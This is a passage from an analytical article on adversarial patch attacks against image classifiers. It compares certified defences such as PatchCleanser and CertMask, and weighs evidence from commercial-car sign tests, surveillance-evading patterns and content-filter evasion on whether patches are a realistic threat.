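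| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 | 13.4 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| BagCert | 45.3 | 27.8 | 22.7 | 18.0 |
| *PatchGuard*, BagNet-17 | 54.6 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 81.6 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| PatchCleanser, ViT-B/16 | 83.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
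| *CertMask*, ViT-B/16 (as claimed) | 84.5 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 74.0 |

The figures in the last row come from *CertMask* (2025), which is designed to work without the second round of masks. It arranges the masks so that every possible patch is covered by exactly $k$ of them, with $k = 6$ in the main tests. If all the masked copies get the same label, the defence reports that label. If they disagree, it reports the class that appears exactly $k$ times, or the most common class if there isn't one.

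The gain of 11 to 15 points over PatchCleanser calls for caution because the four theorems in *CertMask* prove that the masks cover the patch often enough, but not that counting labels then gives the right answer. Suppose the picture shows a banana, and the six copies that hide the patch get the label "banana". The patch is visible in all the others, so in the worst case the attacker controls their labels and could make the six copies that hide some other spot get the label "toaster". A picture of a real toaster with a patch on that other spot could produce the same set of labels, so no rule that uses a single round of masking can always tell the two cases apart. PatchCleanser's second round resolves this ambiguity.

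Nobody has shown that a real patch can control the labels this precisely, but a certificate has to rule out the possibility. Unless *CertMask*'s check excludes such cases, its figures measure how well the classifier tolerates a single mask. Certified accuracy for a 3% patch was higher with $k = 1$ (78.6%) than with $k = 6$ (74.0%), although with $k = 1$ a single stray label could make the rule give the wrong result.

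The method is also not obviously faster. It calls for a number of masks that grows with $k$ and with the tightness of the fit. For a 32-pixel patch and the 48-pixel masks used in the tests, its formula gives

$$\left\lceil \frac{3 \times 224}{48 - 32} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{2 \times 224}{48 - 32} \right\rceil = 42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$$

copies of every picture. PatchCleanser needs 36 if all the copies agree, and about 1,300 at worst.

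### Raising an alarm instead of correcting the label

It is easier to certify that a defence will detect a patch than that it will recover the right label. Minority Reports, a 2020 method, also slides a mask over the picture, but raises an alarm when the labels suggest an attack. When Xiang and colleagues gave it the same masks as PatchCleanser, it certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet pictures against a 2% patch, but its clean accuracy was lower at that setting. When clean accuracy was around 84%, both defences certified about 60%.

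An attacker who can't change the label can still set off the alarm every time. That may be acceptable at a checkout, where an employee can step in, but it is a serious problem for a driverless vehicle. *PatchGuard++* (2021) reduces computation by masking the feature map of a network with small receptive fields, so the picture goes through the network only once. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) evaluates certified detection for patches from 16 to 112 pixels wide and measures false alarms on clean pictures.

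Certificates of recovery also have a practical limit. PatchCleanser's check needs the true label, so it can be run on a test set but not on a new picture from a camera. Its certified accuracy estimates how often the defence will work in use, but doesn't identify which pictures it will work on. *MRCert* (2026) tries to solve this by certifying pictures once the system is in use, when they may already contain a patch.

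Other work weakens the guarantee to certify more images. A top-k certificate guarantees only that the right class stays among the $k$ highest-ranked. For a 1% patch on ImageNet, *PatchGuard*'s certified accuracy rises from 32.3% to 54.8% when the right class need only stay in the top five. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports a method that still certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of samples with a patch 96 pixels wide.

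### When the patch's size is unknown

PatchGuard, PatchCleanser and CertMask all need an upper limit on the patch's size to choose their masks. Overestimating the size is safe and lowers accuracy only slightly. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 89.0% of pictures against a 1% patch with masks of the right size, and 86.0% with masks made for a 4.5% patch. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy also declines gradually as the estimate grows, and its clean accuracy hardly changes. Underestimating the size is much worse, because the proof no longer holds if no mask fully covers the patch.

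*Filtered-ViT* (2025) does not need an estimate of the patch size and aims to resist several patches at once. Before a vision transformer classifies the picture, a filter replaces each pixel with a colour close to most of those around it, using windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. With four patches in the corners, each covering 1% of the picture, accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 79.8% on clean pictures. These are test results without a certificate. The patches were made with the standard method of Karmon and colleagues, and the paper describes no adaptation to the filter, so an attacker who knows about the filter might do considerably better.

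The filter's small windows are another reason for doubt. A patch covering 1% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture is about 22 pixels wide. For every pixel in its central 16-by-16 area, even the largest window contains only patch colours, so the filter can smooth the pattern there but can't replace it with colours from the rest of the picture.

### Outside the certificate's limits

The standard certificate covers one square patch of limited size. A larger, differently shaped or additional patch doesn't necessarily defeat the defence, but the proof no longer applies. Xiang and colleagues measured how much certified accuracy remains when the masks allow for stronger attackers:

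| Attacker's patch | Certified accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|
| One square, 2% of the picture | 62.1% |
| One square, 8.2% (64 pixels wide) | 46.1% |
| One square, 25% (112 pixels wide) | 20.5% |
| One square, 1%, on 500 pictures | 68.2% |
| Any rectangle of up to 1%, on 500 pictures | 49.8% |
| Two squares of 1% each, on 500 pictures | 45.8% |

Certified defenses are usually tested against patches covering at most 3% of the image, but Brown and colleagues needed about 10% for the original attack. At that size, the strongest accepted certificate covers fewer than half of ImageNet images.

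Defending against long, thin patches takes masks of several shapes. Xiang and colleagues show that six rectangular shapes, from 5 by 224 pixels to 224 by 5, are enough to cover any rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image. For two patches, the defence has to try pairs of masks in each round, and it can certify an image only if the classifier gives the right label under every combination of four masks. With 36 basic masks, that would be 82,251 combinations per image. The number grows so quickly with each extra patch that certifying against many small pieces, such as He and colleagues' dispersed patches, becomes impractical.

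## Are patches a realistic threat to deployed systems?

A universal patch could mislead some deployed systems, but most attackers have an easier way to get the same result. In a 2024 test on four commercial cars, stickers meant to hide a road sign failed in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. In a 2019 study, people who evaded image filters for profit added noise to pictures, rotated them and covered parts of them. The threat is most plausible where a system gives one label to a whole picture and the attacker supplies that picture, as with uploads to social media.

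### The case for taking patches seriously

Brown and colleagues argued in 2017 that patches are a realistic threat because an attacker can use a shared patch without knowing anything about the scene. Often nobody checks the classifier's input, and anyone who notices the sticker may take it for art. Much of the argument is about cost. Once a patch has been made, each later user pays only to print it, while an attack that needs a new computation for each image incurs that expense every time.

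Attackers can also guess something about the systems they face, because companies often build vision systems from networks pretrained on ImageNet. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) makes this point, although it is sceptical about most attacks on machine learning. NIST classes patches as evasion attacks, a category based on when an attack happens, not how likely it is. The paper rates evasion as more realistic than poisoning the training data or extracting information from a model, because an evasion attacker needs to know less. These ratings are Raff and colleagues' own judgement about an average company.

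### The case against

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what an attacker with a real goal would do. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could compute stickers for it, as Eykholt and colleagues did, but could also cover the sign with a picture of another one, put a bag over it or knock it down. These simpler methods take no knowledge of machine learning, and knocking the sign down works against every model in any light. Designers of self-driving cars already have to plan for signs that have blown over, so their cars need a safe way to handle a missed sign.

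Other popular examples have the same weakness. A driver who alters a licence plate to confuse a plate reader may only cause a person to check the photograph, so a spray that makes the plate unreadable to people as well would work better. An impostor at a guarded door has to fool the guard as well as the camera, which a good prosthetic mask could do.

Gilmer and colleagues were mainly criticising research on defences against faint changes, but their question applies to patches too: would someone with the stated goal choose this method over one that involves no machine learning? Justin Gilmer had co-written the patch paper a year earlier, and both papers reject the assumption that an attacker must keep the change small. His co-author Ian Goodfellow thinks it also matters for security whether an error is easy to find and repeat, and whether many models share it. These criteria favour the patch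 somewhat more, because a universal patch is repeatable by design, although patches made on older networks seldom produce their target label on newer ones.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, base their argument on what attackers do in practice. A security company gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its deep-learning detector had been unsure about. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, in which the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

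This evidence concerns web pages, not photographs, and it comes only from pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would miss any page an attacker had computed that the detector confidently accepted. The team acknowledged in 2023 that they could not yet prove the claim in their title. The finding also applies more to people who make patches than to people who use them, since someone can print another person's patch without computing any gradients.

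A shared patch still has to work on a model its maker has never seen. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers succeeded at most 33% of the time with partial knowledge of a model, versus 100% with full knowledge. They add that retraining a model every few months can make an existing attack much less effective, so a patch posted online would be useful for less time.

Raff and colleagues also doubt that people will ignore a strange sticker. One of their examples is a printed patch worn on a hat to prevent face recognition. Anyone who sees it can guess that the wearer is hiding from the cameras, so the patch may attract the attention it was meant to avoid. Brown and colleagues' point about art is more convincing for a sticker on a wall or a table than for one that someone wears.

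### Why one label per scene matters

Researchers often call a network robust if it still labels a certain share of altered test images correctly. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), it is unclear how this standard applies to deployed vision models. It is hard to apply to patches largely because few deployed systems give one label to a whole scene.

An object detector can report both the banana and the toaster, so Brown and colleagues expected their sticker not to affect the rest of a detector's output. Labarbarie and colleagues did lower a detector's accuracy with a patch, but their patch had a different aim.

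An attacker who wants a car to fail to detect a pedestrian needs a pattern that lowers the detector's score for the pedestrian. This requires a different objective from an attack on a classifier, and usually a patch on or near the person. Making the detector report an extra object, such as a toaster, doesn't help. A 90% success rate on an ImageNet classifier is therefore weak evidence about whether a patch will make a detector miss something.

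### Systems that do label a whole picture or crop

Patch attacks are best suited to content moderation. The attacker wants a filter to accept a forbidden picture and controls every pixel of the upload, so printing and lighting don't matter. The patch can be large, because viewers still get what they want from a picture with a tenth of it covered. Gilmer and colleagues describe how people who stream pay-per-view boxing without permission crop or re-film the video to get past automatic checks, and viewers tolerate the altered video.

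An attacker may also have the weights of a suitable model, since Yahoo released its detector of explicit images in 2017. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) used an established method that makes faint changes to an image to create 200 adversarial examples for this detector, and it accepted all 200. They computed each example for a single picture, so the result doesn't measure how well a universal patch would work.

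However, the filter is rarely the only obstacle. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a site might ban a user after the first forbidden upload, which would leave little room for trial and error. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop bulk attacks, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system responds with a delay, so an attacker can't easily tell what worked.

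At a checkout that identifies products by camera, a thief might try to use a patch to pass off an expensive product as a cheap one. A sticker can cover much of the package, and the camera is close. Printed patches have reduced the accuracy of product recognition on two shopping platforms, but they were untargeted, and a random wrong label could just as well raise the price or bring an employee over. The thief would need a targeted patch that works on that shop's model. Putting the product in a cheaper one's packaging may be easier, and would also fool an employee who glances at the basket.

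Some road-sign systems first locate the sign and then classify the crop, so a sticker on the sign covers the same fraction of the crop at any distance. A successful attack could make the car misread a speed limit or miss a stop sign, which could be fatal. But the car's camera captures the sign in many frames, from changing distances, and a driver may also see the sign. If the detector already distinguishes between types of sign, the attacker has to fool it too.

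Attackers have less to gain from fooling image search. A seller who wants a product to appear among the results for a more popular one controls the whole picture, but a strange pattern on the product photograph could put shoppers off. Many search systems also compare feature vectors instead of assigning a label, so a patch optimised for the label "toaster" may not move a picture closer to photographs of toasters. An attacker who wants to disrupt other people's searches would have to get the sticker into the scenes they photograph, and most of them would just take another picture.

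### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, a car's sign reader. The attack, made without access to the car's model, used speed-limit signs with changes meant to be barely noticeable to people, unlike a patch. The paper reports that the signs consistently fooled the car in real driving conditions, but a test on one car doesn't show how common the weakness is.

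Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested sticker attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They chose RP2, SIB and FTE, the three published sticker attacks that had already worked in physical tests on models other than those used to make them. All three aim to stop a detector from reporting a sign. The code was not public, so they rebuilt the attacks, and their versions did about as well as the originals or better on the models used to make them. They computed the patterns on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and stuck the printed patches on real signs.

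Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs, which gives five pairs of car and sign. The team drove each car towards each sign three times per attack, at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure. The results were the same in all three runs of every combination:

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models, original paper | Pairs fooled, made on YOLO v5 | Pairs fooled, made on Faster R-CNN |
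|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had the best published results, including a success on a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars. Both successes were against the same car's stop sign recognition, so an attacker who could try all six patterns would have defeated one of the five pairs of car and sign type every time.

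Three runs are too few to settle whether the attack works for any single combination. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. The slow speed probably also helped the cars detect the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before the sign at 5 miles per hour but less than 5 seconds at 25 miles per hour, so at the higher speed its camera has fewer chances to detect it.

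Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by five brands but tested only one model from each of four, so the estimate is probably much too high.

They also found that most of the cars remember signs. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. A car with such a memory makes hiding a sign harder, because the attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are $n$ such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability $h$, independently of the others, then

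$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = h^n$$

If an attack has a probability $h = 0.9$ of hiding a sign at each of $n = 10$ moments, the sign stays hidden throughout only 35% of the time. The car's memory also makes it easier to create a false sign. If a fake has a 10% chance of being detected at each of ten moments, the car reports it at least once in 65% of cases. In one analysis, some hiding attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less against systems that remember earlier detections, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

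Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed, though. None of the six patterns worked on the one car without memory, while two worked on a car that had it. Unfamiliar models probably matter at least as much.

A universal patch such as the toaster sticker adds evidence for a class, so its closest counterpart on the road is an appearing attack, a pattern that makes a car report a sign that isn't there. Memory would help that attack, but Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars.

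### Patterns against surveillance cameras

In August 2026, two projects presented patterns meant to hide people or cars from camera software. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes one of them, Bill Swearingen's noRecognition. Swearingen and Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose licence-plate readers police use, during the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen told TechCrunch that the test had proved the pattern effective. Donut Media planned to publish its video later, so at that point the evidence was his own account.

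Swearingen generates the patterns by trial and error. A model proposes a pattern, detection software examines an object that carries it, and the model changes the pattern if the software still recognises the object. He says he has run about 31 million tests and that his patterns defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. He says some of these are part of systems associated with Flock, the body-camera maker Axon and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. A commercial product may use a modified version of such software along with other checks, so a pattern that defeats the open-source version may not defeat the product.

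The second project is a shirt by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert. PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You're Not Human* reports that he tested it on YOLO, an open-source detector. Weckert says the pattern breaks up the outline of the body so that the detector can't join the parts into one figure. Testing his explanation would require comparing the shirt with an ordinary one that is just as colourful.

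Both projects are public tests against detectors, so they are weak evidence about universal patches on classifiers. The patterns cover most of a car or a torso and are meant to prevent detection rather than produce a chosen label. The cameras also keep recording, so anyone watching the footage can still see the car. Swearingen's test would be more convincing if it included the number of passes, the camera's output for each one, and a control run with an ordinary patterned wrap.

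The projects do support one part of Brown and colleagues' argument. Swearingen wants to give people a way to "opt out of being tracked". Such people may not care whether bystanders notice the pattern, and they may be willing to use one that someone else computed.

### Documented misuse

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They reported this in February 2023, and the search covers only incidents that someone had noticed and reported by then. A company that never examines the image may mistake a patch attack for an ordinary classification error.

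The clearest evidence of real attacks on image classifiers comes from Yuan and colleagues. They collected about 4 million images from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, and looked for pornographic advertisements that someone had altered to get past filters. They found 4,353. These were the most common methods, and some pictures combined several:

| Method | Share of the altered pictures |
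|---|---|
| Adding noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotating it | 24.9% |
| Blurring it | 19.0% |

Four widely available detectors each recognised between 28.5% and 39.7% of these pictures, and 35.6% got past all four. These figures overstate how often such tricks work, because Yuan and colleagues kept only pictures that at least one of the detectors had missed.

Covering part of a picture is the closest of these methods to a patch. The advertisers hid the areas that would identify the picture as forbidden, for instance with images of lips, and left enough visible to interest a viewer. This removes evidence for the forbidden class. An optimised patch can also add evidence for another class, which the advertisers apparently didn't need. Yuan and colleagues showed with other pictures that noise, blur or a 45-degree rotation made two of the detectors much less reliable.

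They also looked for adversarial examples with nearly invisible changes that evaded all four detectors, and found none. Their own detector would probably have caught such pictures, since it recognised 196 of the 200 they had made as a test. They concluded that the advertisers likely relied on a fixed set of tricks rather than gradients. The check was for faint changes, so it doesn't directly rule out visible optimised patches. A picture with such a patch could have been counted in the table as a covered picture.

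The advertisers' methods cost almost nothing, and they could tolerate losing accounts. Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved by the end of August 2018, but 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active. With such uneven enforcement, advertisers have little reason to compute a better attack. That could change if filters learn to handle noise and rotation, because the simple tricks would then stop working.

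### How common attacks must be before a defence pays

Raff and colleagues compare the cost of attacks with the cost of defending against them. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that a robust model gives up and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model then breaks even when

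$$p A = z$$

If 1% of inputs are attacks and the ordinary model is 95% accurate, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it does worse overall. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies do not need robust models immediately, particularly since training one costs extra.

The second assumption is too generous to patch defences. A certificate guarantees the right label for only some of the attacked pictures. If $R$ is that share and an error caused by an attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary one, the condition becomes

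$$p = \frac{z}{z + kR}$$

PatchCleanser with ViT-B/16 lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 0.9 percentage points and certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. If an error caused by a patch is as harmful as an ordinary error, the defense breaks even when about 1.4% of inputs, or one in 70, carry such a patch. If it is 100 times as harmful, one in about 6,900 is enough. Neither threshold accounts for the extra computation.

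A photo-sorting app is unlikely to reach the first rate. A moderation filter that faces organised advertisers might, but the advertisers would have to use small patches, and the certificate wouldn't cover noise or rotation. Raff and colleagues recommend that companies check a random sample of their system's predictions by hand, which would let them estimate $p$ before they pay for a defence.
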